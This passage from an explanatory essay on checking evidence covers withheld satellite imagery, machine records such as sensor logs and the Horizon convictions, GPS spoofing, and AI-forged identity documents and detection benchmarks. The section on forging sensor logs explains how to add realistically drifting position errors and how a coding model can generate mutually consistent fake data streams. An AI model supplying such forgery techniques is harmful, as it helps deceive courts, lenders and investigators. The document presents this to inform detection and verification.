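Planet had reopened access by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). By November, however, restrictions had spread to wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no US forces are officially stationed, according to a New York Times report cited in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). Planet again told clients that it was acting on a government request. An expert interviewed in April for *It probably will start a precedent* had worried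 that such restrictions would be repeated.

Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reports that officials feared Iran would use the pictures to target American troops. Recent high-resolution images would plausibly help with that, and a delay of a few days would reduce their value against moving targets. An indefinite block hinders verification more than a short delay does, and Iran may have other suppliers. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, noted that China could easily supply pictures of the same areas, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). The House Intelligence Committee has nevertheless asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole industry.

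The formula from the warehouse example gives a rough idea of how much harder checking becomes when satellite operators withhold images. Suppose that g, here the chance that a commercial image of a real strike's damage reaches the public, is 0.9 when operators publish freely and 0.1 when they withhold images. Suppose also that the forgery rate is 0.05 and that an editor initially thinks there is a 20% chance the strike happened.

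| | Operators publish (g = 0.9) | Operators withhold (g = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Credence if an image of the damage appears | 82% | 42% |
| Credence if no image appears | 2% | 18% |

When operators withhold images, the absence of a picture is almost no evidence against a claim. An editor then can't dismiss a false claim for lack of a picture, as she could when operators published freely. The forgery rate may also rise, an effect the table does not include. DW observed that fabricated images increasingly filled the gap the restrictions left.

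Public satellites limit the damage that forged images can do. In May 2026, the Washington Post identified at least 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment at 15 American bases and other military sites in six Gulf states. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, explains that the newspaper started with 128 images published by Iranian state-affiliated media, which had an obvious motive to exaggerate, and compared 109 of them with Sentinel-2 images. Agreement between the two is strong evidence because Iran does not control the European Sentinel-2 archive.

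But Sentinel-2's smallest pixels are 10 meters across, so a 20-meter dome covers about four of them. Its images can show that a building has gone or that the ground has burned, but not what kind of building it was or which weapon hit it. Human-rights investigators and arms inspectors often need details that only high-resolution images show. A coarse image could even make a fake more believable. If an editor in a hurry had checked the Tehran Times picture against a coarse image of the Bahrain base taken after the real strikes, the image might have shown a change in the right spot, and the editor could have taken that as confirmation.

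### Hidden sites and denied images

Some altered images come from the suppliers themselves. In 2013, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists bought an aerial image of Volkel Air Base in the Netherlands in which trees, fields and invented roads replaced a weapons storage area. In August 2026, the Finnish broadcaster Yle reported that the Russian service Yandex Maps had covered a military site near St. Petersburg with squares of copied forest. Strick found a similar patch of forest over a military area in Seoul on South Korea's Naver Maps.

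Tracing the Volkel image to its seller would have confirmed its origin, but the landscape it showed was false. A digital signature would not have helped, because the seller would have signed the altered version. The useful check is to compare the image with one from a supplier in another country. For example, Google Earth blurs the site in Seoul, but an archive kept by the mapping company Esri shows its buildings and roads.

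Crude concealment can also reveal a site. In 2018, Kristensen's colleagues reported that Yandex had blurred more than 300 military sites in Israel and Turkey, revealing their locations. An AI image generator could instead cover a site with a believable farm. The Federation expects that such a fake would not deceive another country's military intelligence but could seriously hamper outside researchers, who depend on public platforms.

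Governments can also dismiss a real image as fake, and researchers call the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. Satellite images helped document the US strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab on February 28, 2026, and early in the war they showed more damage to American bases than the Trump administration had acknowledged. Alimardani and Rigot open *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (2026) with the Minab strike and argue that AI lets every side replace documented reality with permanent doubt. The Federation imagines a military that bombs a school and responds to the evidence with an AI-generated image of the school intact.

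Such a denial is easy to refute if several operators publish their own images of the school, but much harder if they withhold them. In 2026 the request to withhold images came from one of the governments whose strikes and losses they showed. The danger to troops was real, so the request doesn't prove that the government had a motive to hide anything, but outsiders had fewer ways to check its claims. Operators keep the images they collect, so they can release them later. In early July, about four months after the war began, Planet released images that gave one of the clearest views yet of the damage to Iranian military sites, as Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) reports.

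## Sensor logs and other machine records

Richard Dabate told Connecticut police that an intruder had shot his wife, Connie, at about 9 a.m. on December 23, 2015. Her Fitbit, a wearable step counter, recorded her walking about 1,200 feet between 9:18 and 10:05, when, by his account, she was already dead. A jury convicted him of her murder in 2022.

A sensor or other logging device writes its entries automatically, before anyone knows there will be a dispute. Few people bother to invent such dull entries, and there are so many that an invented set is likely to contain a mistake. The device also has no motive to lie. After radar lost Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 in March 2014, a satellite ground station kept logging brief automatic exchanges with the aircraft for about six hours. The log wasn't designed to track aircraft, but engineers used its timings to work out how far the plane was from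 the satellite.

But the people who build a device or keep its records may have a motive to mislead. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that turned on the full pollution controls only when it detected an emissions test. The testers' instruments recorded accurate readings, but those readings didn't reflect the cars' emissions in normal driving.

### Machines as witnesses

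*Machine Testimony* (2017), by Andrea Roth, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes a general theory of such problems. Roth argues that a court that accepts a breath test result or a software report as true is relying on a claim, as it does with a witness. A witness may lie, speak ambiguously, forget or misperceive, and courts use oaths and cross-examination to guard against this. A machine can fail in comparable ways. Its designer may build in a falsehood, its output may be unclear, its program may contain a mistake, or its operator may enter the wrong data.

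Lawyers cannot usefully cross-examine a machine such as a breathalyzer, so Roth proposes other tests, including standards for design and operation, access for the opposing side to the program and its past results, and questioning of the people behind it. For some machines Roth would also require corroboration. A 2016 murder case in New York showed the value of checking one program against another. Two programs analyzed the same DNA mixture, and only one linked it to the accused, Oral Hillary. The judge excluded the result that linked him to the DNA because the local laboratory had not validated the program, and Hillary was acquitted.

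Roth's theory explains errors and built-in bias better than it explains tampering. Cross-examining the designer of a step counter would not reveal that somebody had edited its data file. Roth also advised the drafters of a proposed US rule on machine evidence, since postponed, that it should cover "computer-generated conclusions", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

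### The Horizon convictions

Courts in England and Wales start from the opposite assumption, that "mechanical instruments were in order" at the time in question unless there is evidence to the contrary. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) quotes this classic statement of the presumption, which judges developed for devices such as speedometers and traffic lights.

Courts used to apply a stricter test to computer evidence. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that under section 69 of a 1984 act, a computer document was inadmissible unless somebody showed that the machine had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. The Post Office had complained to the commission that the section's "technical requirements"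 might cause its prosecutions of subpostmasters, who run local branches, to fail, the Law Gazette reports. The repeal took effect in 2000, leaving courts to presume that the computer had worked.

By then the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system that sometimes showed shortfalls in branch accounts when no money was missing. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. In May 2024 an act of Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions.

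A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it worked. But only the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could examine the system properly. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that subpostmasters were neither IT experts nor forensic accountants. One of them, Seema Misra, went to prison in 2010 while pregnant.

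A mostly reliable system can lead to wrongful convictions, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose one subpostmaster in 1,000 steals, Horizon always shows the theft as a shortfall, and it also shows a false shortfall for one honest subpostmaster in 200. The odds of theft start at 1 to 999, and a shortfall multiplies them by 200, so a subpostmaster with a shortfall has only about a 17% chance of being a thief. A court that presumes the computer was right treats that chance as close to 100%.

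Tampering was also possible, because Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, as the High Court found in 2019. The Post Office held the records and brought many of the prosecutions, whereas a phone company usually has no stake in a case.

When the Ministry of Justice opened a review of the presumption in January 2025, the minister Sarah Sackman said that a "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence could devastate people's lives. But the presumption may not be solely to blame, because the old rule in section 69 was also a weak safeguard. The House of Lords had ruled in 1993 that a witness familiar with a computer could vouch for it without being an expert, so a Post Office manager might have sincerely vouched for Horizon. Still, section 69 made the prosecution address the system's reliability, which would have given a defense lawyer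 a claim to challenge.

Denmark had a similar problem with phone records. In 2019 the authorities discovered that police software had dropped some data when converting phone companies' files, and that some records linked phones to the wrong masts. They ordered a review of more than 10,000 cases and released 32 prisoners. The phone companies had no reason to mislead anyone, and nobody had forged anything.

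### Where reform stands

In a call for evidence that closed in April 2025, the Ministry of Justice proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts and automated fraud reports. The reform would exclude what a device "merely" captures or records, such as breathalyzer readouts and data extracted from phones. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, suggested a similar line between software output and recordings of human actions or natural phenomena.

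That line would be hard to draw for most records in this section. A phone calculates each position in its log from the arrival times of satellite signals, and software often fills gaps and smooths the track. A breathalyzer also calculates its result from a sensor reading. The Danish errors arose in a conversion program that most people would have thought just copied a recording.

Members of the House of Lords tried to move faster by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. Their amendment would have ended the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. In the March 10 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, said he thought the minister was determined to use court rules instead. He cited a letter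 in which she said that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and that Germany requires systems to pass formal tests. He added that criminal courts in those countries had not ground to a halt. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a computer's output without proper access to the system, and said that AI hallucinations and deepfakes made the presumption untrue.

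The sponsors withdrew the amendment, and the bill became law on April 29, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026). Two days later, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal courts' rules, approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. That worry is reasonable because computers produce evidence in nearly every prosecution, but it carries less weight when the prosecutor owns the computer, as the Post Office did.

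The draft changes are meant to help courts apply two sections on hearsay. One requires proof that any information people entered into a machine was accurate, but expressly keeps the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. The draft would therefore probably not change the presumption. The rules that the committee made in June, most of which took effect on October 5, did not change the part on hearsay. The presumption still appears to be in force in December 2026.

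Convictions from before Horizon are also in dispute. Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program, ran from floppy disks in individual branches. The government has agreed to compensate Capture's victims, but the Post Office is opposing the first appeal. In June 2026 an influential group told the Post Office that there was a "clear case" that Capture convictions were unsafe (Flinders, 2026, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*).

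### What a forger has to get right

A driver can type the coordinates of Leeds into a van's log to make it seem that the van was there, but the entries must then match other records, many of them held by other people.

| Record | What it should agree with |
|---|---|
| Vehicle or phone position log | Toll cameras, card payments, the phone network's records |
| Ship tracking signals | Port records, satellite images, other ships' receivers |
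| Aircraft tracking signals | Air traffic radar, hobbyists' receivers |
| Phone call records | The other caller's network |
| Wearables | The manufacturer's server, the wearer's phone |
| Car and flight recorders | Damage, skid marks, radar, maintenance files |
| Industrial telemetry | Power use, deliveries, the control room's archive |
| Medical signals | The patient's notes, earlier and later tests |
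| Scientific instruments | The instrument's raw files, repeat experiments |

Realistic noise is a less obvious difficulty for a forger. Suppose a forger invents positions for a parked van, one every second, and adds random errors of about 3 meters to imitate a real receiver. If each error is independent of the one before, the van will typically jump about 4 meters north or south between entries (3 × √2), a speed of about 15 kilometers an hour, while the forged speed column shows zero. A real receiver's errors drift slowly because the satellites' positions and the reflections from nearby buildings change slowly, so a parked van seems to wander a little over several minutes.

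Copying real data avoids this problem but can leave detectable repetition. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges until researchers discovered it in 2010, recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them to the plant's operators in a loop (Langner, *To Kill a Centrifuge*, 2013). Real sensors practically never repeat a long series of readings exactly, so a simple search for repeated stretches would have exposed the trick, but nobody was looking for them.

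### Consistent fakes across many streams

A forger used to need a different skill for each kind of record. Now a coding model can write a program that starts from one invented journey and calculates the positions, speeds, heart rate and phone connections it would have produced, so the records agree with each other. Adding slowly drifting errors to the positions takes a few more lines of code, once somebody knows they are needed.

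This gives the forger consistent files on their own devices, but it does not add an entry to a phone company's database. It helps most when the forger already has the other side's records and can fit the invented ones around them. An investigator therefore gets a much stronger test by asking for a suspect's log before revealing the phone company's records.

Research on generating time series, or sequences of readings, provides the most relevant figures for sensor data. In *Time-series Generative Adversarial Networks*, Yoon, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2019) trained a generator on 28 measurements from a house, such as temperature, humidity and electricity use. They then trained a small classifier to tell real stretches of 24 readings from generated ones, and it was right about 74% of the time. In *Diffusion-TS*, Yuan and Qiao (2024) ran the same test with a diffusion model, and the classifier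 was right only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At that accuracy, when the classifier labels data as real, the odds that they are real increase by a factor of about 1.6.

Those stretches covered only four hours, and a stronger classifier or a longer record might have revealed more. The generators also produced typical household data, but a forger has to fake a particular event at a particular time and match other people's records.

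Researchers have tested forged medical data more directly. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues altered three-dimensional lung scans to add or remove signs of cancer, then gave them to three radiologists. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with added tumors and called 94% of those with removed tumors healthy. After learning of the manipulation, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with added tumors and 87% of those with removed tumors. The team also showed, with a hospital's permission, that an intruder could intercept scans on its internal network between the scanner and the archive. The team altered genuine scans, so nearly everything in each file was real, including the patient's anatomy.

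Thambawita and colleagues (2021), in *DeepFake Electrocardiograms Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained a generator on 7,233 normal heart traces. A commercial program that doctors use to read such traces classed about 81% of 150,000 generated ones as normal. This shows that the generated traces looked medically plausible. It is weaker evidence that they would pass as genuine, because the program assesses heart health and assumes that each trace came from a real heart.

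In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) asked more than 800 people to tell real microscope pictures of tissue from AI-generated ones. People with relevant experience were right about 69% of the time and the others about 55%. If the experienced group was equally accurate on real and fake pictures, their judgment that a picture was real multiplied the odds that it was real by about 2.3. The radiologists who judged synthetic X-rays did slightly better.

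Fake tables of results can be easier to detect. In *Large Language Model Advanced Data Analysis Abuse to Create a Fake Data Set in Medical Research*, Taloni, Scorcia and Giannaccare (2023) had GPT-4 invent a clinical trial of two eye operations, with data on 300 eyes that favored the operation they had chosen. Two specialists who examined the data for the journal Nature found patients whose recorded sex did not match their names, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no correlation between measurements before and after surgery. Newer models would avoid some of these mistakes, and a forger who has read about them can ask for the right correlations.

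There is much less evidence about other machine records. No published study appears to have tested whether investigators or jurors can tell fabricated phone records, vehicle logs or wearable data from real ones, or measured how often parties submit such fabrications. These forgeries are hard to count because good ones go undetected and cases involving bad ones may settle quietly. They are probably becoming more common, since tools now do the work that used to make it difficult to forge several streams of data together, but any figure for the forgery rate would be a guess.

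### False signals and false logs

A log can also be false when nobody has altered it. A GPS receiver calculates its position from the timing of faint radio signals from satellites. In spoofing, a nearby transmitter drowns out those signals with stronger imitations, so the receiver calculates a false position and records it.

In 2013 Todd Humphreys and colleagues at the University of Texas spoofed the GPS receivers on a 65-meter yacht in the Mediterranean, with its owner's consent. The yacht turned off its course while the display on the bridge showed it sailing straight ahead. In June 2017, the GPS positions of about 20 ships in the Black Sea put them at an airport. *Above Us Only Stars* (C4ADS, 2019), a report by an American research group, found 9,883 suspected cases of spoofing in and around Russia, Crimea and Syria, affecting 1,311 civilian ships. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operators,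 estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August.

Spoofing is often easy to notice because it affects everyone nearby, so twenty ships may all appear to be at one airport. A fabricated log usually concerns one vehicle, so it cannot be spotted this way. People who spoof signals are also often trying to confuse drones or missiles, and do not care what ships' logs record. But a dishonest captain can blame a suspicious track on real interference.

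Ship tracking data can also be forged. Ships broadcast their identity and position by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which does not verify the sender. In June 2021, public tracking sites showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both in port in Odesa. *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (Bergman, 2021) identified false tracks for nearly 100 warships from 14 countries and used satellite images to confirm that ships were not at the reported positions. It is unclear whether the forgers broadcast false radio messages or sent false data directly to the tracking sites. Either way, the ships' own receivers were working normally, and their logs would have been the best evidence against the false tracks.

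Some truck drivers in Europe have put a magnet on the sensor that signals to the truck's recorder whether the wheels are turning, so that the recorder logs a rest break while the truck is moving. The European Union responded by requiring newer recorders to compare that sensor's motion data with a second, independent source.

Several sensors can also agree because someone has faked the signal they all record. In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO project, which looks for gravitational waves, secretly moved the mirrors in its detectors in Washington State and Louisiana to imitate a passing wave. It was a planned test of their colleagues, who spent months analyzing the signal and drafted a paper before the organizers revealed the test in March 2011. The detectors were 3,000 kilometers apart and their data were genuine records of moving mirrors, but they were not independent evidence of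 a wave.

One defense is to authenticate the incoming signal. Europe's Galileo satellites have offered this to civilian users since July 2025, so a suitable receiver can check that a navigation message came from Galileo. Civilian GPS signals have no equivalent in general use. Even with Galileo, an attacker can record the genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, which changes the position the receiver calculates without changing the message.

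### Signing at the sensor

The most developed system for protecting a log from tampering by its holder belongs to the organization that monitors compliance with the treaty banning nuclear tests. Its network has 337 planned facilities worldwide, most of them already running. They detect underground shocks, sound waves in the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air and airborne radioactive particles. Many are run by local staff in the countries being monitored, so the organization has to trust data from sensors that an interested party can reach.

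During the Cold War, the United States hoped to put seismic sensors in the Soviet Union, and Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on how to make their data trustworthy. The monitoring country needed to know that nobody had altered the data. The host country needed to read it, to be sure that the equipment was not sending out anything else, so the data could not be encrypted. A code based on a shared secret key would let the host read the data, but anyone able to check such a code can also forge it. The host could then accuse the monitors of inventing an explosion, and no third country could tell who was right. With a digital signature, only the sensor holds the secret key, so everybody else can check the data but not forge it.

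Stations in the network now sign their data close to the sensor and send them to a center in Vienna, which shares them with member states. The signed data include the time and status reports, such as whether someone has opened the equipment housing or the vault door. A forger can alter most logs by editing the file, but editing these data would invalidate the signature. A host country that wants to change a reading must get the key out of protected hardware without triggering an alarm.

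The signature does not show whether an explosion or an earthquake moved the ground. A country could also set off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. The main protection against both problems is the large number of stations. More than 100 of them detected North Korea's nuclear test in September 2017, and no single host controls enough stations to hide or invent such an event.

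A signature also cannot ensure that a host sends its data. In August 2019, an explosion at a Russian missile test site on the White Sea killed several people and briefly raised radiation levels nearby. Within days, four Russian stations that measure radioactive particles stopped transmitting. Some later resumed and sent at least part of the missing data. A gap at one station is hard to interpret if that station often breaks down. But if each station is offline one day in 20 for unrelated reasons, all four would be offline together by chance on about one day in 160,000, so a common cause is far more likely. That cause could still have been innocent, such as a shared communications failure.

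## Official documents

A passport convinces a bank clerk who has never met the customer, mainly because of things the customer doesn't control. A government office the clerk knows about issued it after checking the customer's identity, and keeps its own record. The booklet is also hard to copy. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *One in every 100 identity check failures involves a deepfake document* (2026) lists holograms, etching and microtext among the features that inspectors examine. These safeguards and the risk of prison keep the forgery rate f low. The chance g that a genuine record exists is high because almost everyone entitled to a passport can get one, so the clerk has good reason to doubt a customer who can't produce any identity document.

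Everyday documents have fewer of these protections. A payslip may come from an employer a lender has never heard of, on plain paper or as a PDF. A bank statement comes from a known bank, but customers often print it at home. A shop receipt has no security features, and few shops would look up a sale for a stranger. The main protection for these documents is the chance that the reader will phone the issuer, which deters forgers only if readers sometimes do.

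The US federal rule that exempts sealed public documents from further proof relies on these protections. A 1989 comment in Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules* justifies the state's version by the inconvenience of formal proof and the "slight risk of fraud or forgery". North Carolina's highest court indicated in a 2002 case that signed and certified court records from Florida would qualify, according to a UNC School of Government guide. *Trust But Verify*, a law review article, now calls for abolishing the outlying exemptions and warns that technology has made fakes easier to create than ever. The case for an exemption is strongest when someone can handle the sealed paper itself, and much weaker when they have only a picture of it.

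### What a scan leaves out

In July 2025, US customs officers at the Rainbow Bridge border crossing found a laptop, a card printer, blank plastic cards, a scanner and a paper cutter in Miguel Angel Guevara-Murillo's trunk. He had used them to make counterfeit identity documents, and he pleaded guilty to possessing the equipment, according to *California man pleads guilty to making fake IDs for delivery drivers* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of New York. Making physical fakes requires equipment like this, which officers can find, and the cards have to convince someone who handles them.

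Yurii Nazarenko sold only pictures of false identity documents. His website, OnlyFake, generated at least 10,000 of them between about 2021 and 2024, including US passports and those of about 56 other countries. Customers could choose to have the document look like a scan or like a photograph taken on a table, and could buy up to 1,000 at once. They could use the pictures because many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges let new customers prove their identity with a scan or photograph. In *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, says that Nazarenko faces a maximum of 15 years in prison, the same as Guevara-Murillo. The threat of prison deters forgers less when they work from another country. Nazarenko, a Ukrainian, came to court only after Romania extradited him.

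A picture of a passport shows the layout, typeface, portrait and number, all of which image generators can draw. It can't show how the hologram changes as the page tilts, how the paper feels, or what is on the chip. A little blur or glare also gives the forger an excuse for anything that looks wrong. A bank that accepts pictures therefore has to worry about forged photographs, which are much easier to make than forged passports.

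The prosecutors' statement about OnlyFake does not mention AI. Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs* reports that Nazarenko claimed to use neural networks, which may have been sales talk, and that his fakes cost $15 each in 2020. Sumsub, which sells identity checks, says in *AI Fake IDs and the New KYC Risk* (2026) that making a fake ID with generative AI can cost as little as $15 and take half an hour. If both figures are right, AI has barely changed the price of a false driver's license. AI probably has a larger effect on documents that no website had a template for, such as a letter from a particular employer or a bank certificate with a particular balance.

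General-purpose AI tools could make fake identity documents by the spring of 2025. That April, the Polish investor Borys Musielak made a fake passport with ChatGPT and said it could pass most automated identity checks, though he seems not to have tried it on a bank. Others followed with fake Indian identity cards. According to Biometric Update's *Social buzzes with ChatGPT-generated passports and ID cards*, ChatGPT soon began refusing such requests, and some of its pictures were marked "sample".

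### A balance of 23 won

A fake image of a bank certificate deceived a judge in South Korea. Prosecutors accused a man in his twenties of taking about 320 million won from investors between August and October 2025 by posing as a doctor and businessman. When they asked for a warrant to detain him, he submitted a certificate showing more than 900 million won in an account that held 23 won. The judge refused the warrant because the man seemed able to repay his victims. Asia Business Daily's *Posed as a doctor to defraud investors of 320 million won* reports that about a month later, when he still hadn't paid, prosecutors checked the bank's records of certificates issued online and found that his was fake. They indicted him in February 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Man accused of fraud arrested after prosecutors find he allegedly submitted falsified documents to court* quotes a prosecutor who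 called the AI-generated images "nearly impossible to distinguish with the naked eye".

According to DL News, the man had also presented a record of cryptocurrency holdings and a certificate showing he had passed the national medical examination. One person had made all three documents, so the second and third should have added almost no evidence beyond the first.

The judge could also have considered who was presenting them. Suppose the judge initially saw a 5% chance that the man had the money, and that 90% of people with such a balance would produce a certificate. If one in 100 ordinary people without the money would forge one, the certificate should raise the judge's estimate to 83%. But a man accused of fraud and facing detention has far more reason to forge one. If one in five such men would do so, the certificate should raise the estimate only to 19%, and the judge would have good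 reason to telephone the bank.

South Korean prosecutors had handled a simpler case of AI forgery before. *Illegal drug suspect charged with forgery for AI-generated reference letter* (No, 2024) describes a defendant who submitted a character reference in the name of the head of a local sports association, which a friend had allegedly written with ChatGPT. *How AI reshapes criminal investigations for South Korean prosecutors* (Lee, 2026) reports that the prosecution service is now developing software to detect AI forgeries, partly because of such cases. In the balance case, the bank's issuance records settled the matter without such software.

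### How well people and software spot them

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested judgments of this kind of image in *SYNCRED-BENCH*. They made 600 fakes in English and Chinese, with 100 in each of six groups, including official notices, certificates and receipts, exam papers, and news pages. They used OpenAI's GPT Image 2, which they said was the only generator at the time that could reliably produce such layouts. They also collected 450 real images of the same kinds.

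Twenty university students judged 100 of the fakes and 100 of the real images, with five students looking at each image. By majority vote, the students caught 63% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 27% of the real images. Individual students did worse, mostly because they flagged more real images. Software judged the full set.

| Judge | Fakes caught | Real items flagged | Effect of a "fake" verdict on the odds of a fake | Effect of a "real" verdict on the odds that an item is real |
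|---|---|---|---|---|
| One student | 60.2% | 35.8% | × 1.7 | × 1.6 |
| Majority of five students | 63.0% | 27.0% | × 2.3 | × 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 11.5% | 2.4% | × 4.8 | × 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 69.5% | 4.0% | × 17 | × 3.1 |
| Hive AI (commercial detector) | 75.2% | 0.9% | × 84 | × 4.0 |

A majority vote of five people is only slightly better than one person at spotting fakes. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority would have caught about 69% of the fakes, so some fakes probably fooled most people who saw them. If a lender believes that one payslip in ten is false, a "real" verdict from five colleagues would lower that estimate to about 5%, and a "fake" verdict would raise it only to about 21%.

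The team had edited some of the real items to look like faxes or cropped screenshots, and photographed others off a screen, because the web has few naturally degraded examples. This may have made the students more suspicious of genuine items. But the lay people who judged the SLED-1400 photographs rejected about half of the real receipts, which nobody is known to have degraded. The Hive figure is also uncertain, since it rests on four false alarms among 450 images and on fakes from a single generator. The 15 general-purpose AI models in the test caught 31% of the fakes on average, so the choice of chatbot matters a great deal.

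Making a fake document look like a copy sometimes made it harder for the AI models to catch and sometimes easier. The nine proprietary models' detection rate was 6.5 percentage points lower for fakes that imitated a phone photograph of a document than for clean digital images, and 11.1 points lower for fakes that imitated a photograph of a screen. It was 4.1 points higher for fake scans and 9.4 points higher for fake faxes. Hive caught 95% of the fake screen photographs, a higher rate than for clean images, although there were only 64 such photographs.

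When the models accepted a fake, about two thirds of their explanations cited its orderly layout or template as a sign that it was genuine. Layout was decent evidence when forgers had to rebuild it in design software, but image generators now produce it automatically. The test measured only whether people and software could tell that an image was AI-generated, not whether its contents were true.

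### Notices and photographs of false claims

Generators might refuse to make such images. In *False Claims, Credible Images*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 false claims about real people, places and organizations, on subjects such as elections, health and crime. They asked four commercial generators to present each claim in ten formats. GPT-5.4 scored each image from 1 to 5 on how fully and convincingly it conveyed the claim, and only a 5 counted as a success. The table gives the success rates for plain requests in three of the formats. The "official document" format is an administrative paper with an agency's header, a serial number and a seal.

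| Generator | Official document | Public notice | Documentary photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 69% | 85% | 24% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 70% | 89% | 18% |
| Grok Imagen 2.0 (xAI) | 79% | 92% | 75% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash (ByteDance) | 84% | 90% | 23% |

Three of the four generators were therefore about three to five times as likely to succeed with an official document or notice as with a photograph. Ye and colleagues conclude that developers have put stronger safeguards on photographs. That may explain part of the gap, but these three generators' photographs still averaged about 4 out of 5, so many of them conveyed most of the claim. A forger can write an entire false claim on a notice, including the date and the ministry's name, whereas a photograph can only show a scene that fits the claim. Some of the gap would therefore probably remain even without safeguards.

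AI models also rated how convincing GPT-Image-2's pictures would be as evidence, giving those made from plain requests an average of about 4.1 out of 5. Twenty people who rated a sample ranked the formats in much the same order. Both groups rated how persuasive the images looked, but nobody measured whether readers came to believe the claims, which would also depend on who sent the notice and whether the same information appeared on the ministry's website.

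### Counting AI forgeries

Most statistics on forged documents come from companies that check customers' identities for banks and websites. These companies sell protection against forgery, so they have a reason to publish alarming numbers, and they can count only the fakes they catch. Sumsub reported that AI-assisted forgery rose from 0% to 2% of fake documents in 2025. Digital IT News' *AU10TIX Report Finds AI Identity Fraud Surpassing Forgery* relays AU10TIX's claim that AI-generated identity fraud overtook physical forgery in early 2026. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) gives a figure between the two, but the three firms were counting different things.

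| Firm and period | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis, 2026 | Deepfake documents, images and selfie videos | Failed identity checks | 1% |
| Sumsub, 2025 | Documents made with tools such as ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini | Fake documents it detected | 2% |
| AU10TIX, January–March 2026 | Any sign of AI | All identity checks, including those of honest customers | about 9% |
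| Entrust, September 2024–September 2025 | All digital forgeries, with or without AI | Document fraud | 35% |

When AU10TIX claims that digital forgery has overtaken physical forgery, it counts both AI-generated documents and digitally altered ones, such as a document whose date someone changed in ordinary editing software. Entrust's 35% also covers all digital forgeries, and physical counterfeits were still more common in its data, at 47%. Neither firm's figure shows that AI produces most fake documents.

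Differences in definition don't fully explain the gap between Sumsub's and AU10TIX's figures. Sumsub put the overall rate of identity fraud at 2.2% in 2025. Even if all those frauds had involved fake documents, AI-made documents would have appeared in only about one check in 2,300. AU10TIX found signs of AI in one check in 11, about 200 times as often. Part of the difference must be because AU10TIX's figure includes selfies and is more recent.

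False alarms could explain much of the rest. In the test by Yang and colleagues, two of the three commercial detectors wrongly flagged about 6% of real images. If AU10TIX's software did the same, honest customers would account for well over half of its 9%. The company also described one campaign that reached 1.3 million fraud events in a day, compared with a sample of about 9 million checks for the whole quarter. If the sample included those events, that campaign alone could have raised the average substantially.

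Sumsub's 2% is probably lower than the current share. Sumsub (2025) said in its December forecast that it had first spotted such documents only six months earlier. If it caught none of them in the first half of the year and fakes arrived evenly through the year, the share in the second half was about 4%. Its detectors will also have missed some of the more convincing fakes.

Growth rates are even less informative. TechRadar's *Synthetic ID document fraud is exploding worldwide thanks entirely to Generative AI* relayed Sumsub's claim that the number of fake documents made with AI grew 195% between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025. Sumsub later put the AI share of fake documents in 2024 at 0%, so either it had changed its definition or the starting number was tiny. The rival firm Shufti projects a sixfold rise in deepfake identity fraud in 2026, according to ASIS International's *Deepfake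 identity fraud* (2026). Even if Sumsub's 2% AI share rose sixfold, 88% of fake documents would still be made without AI.

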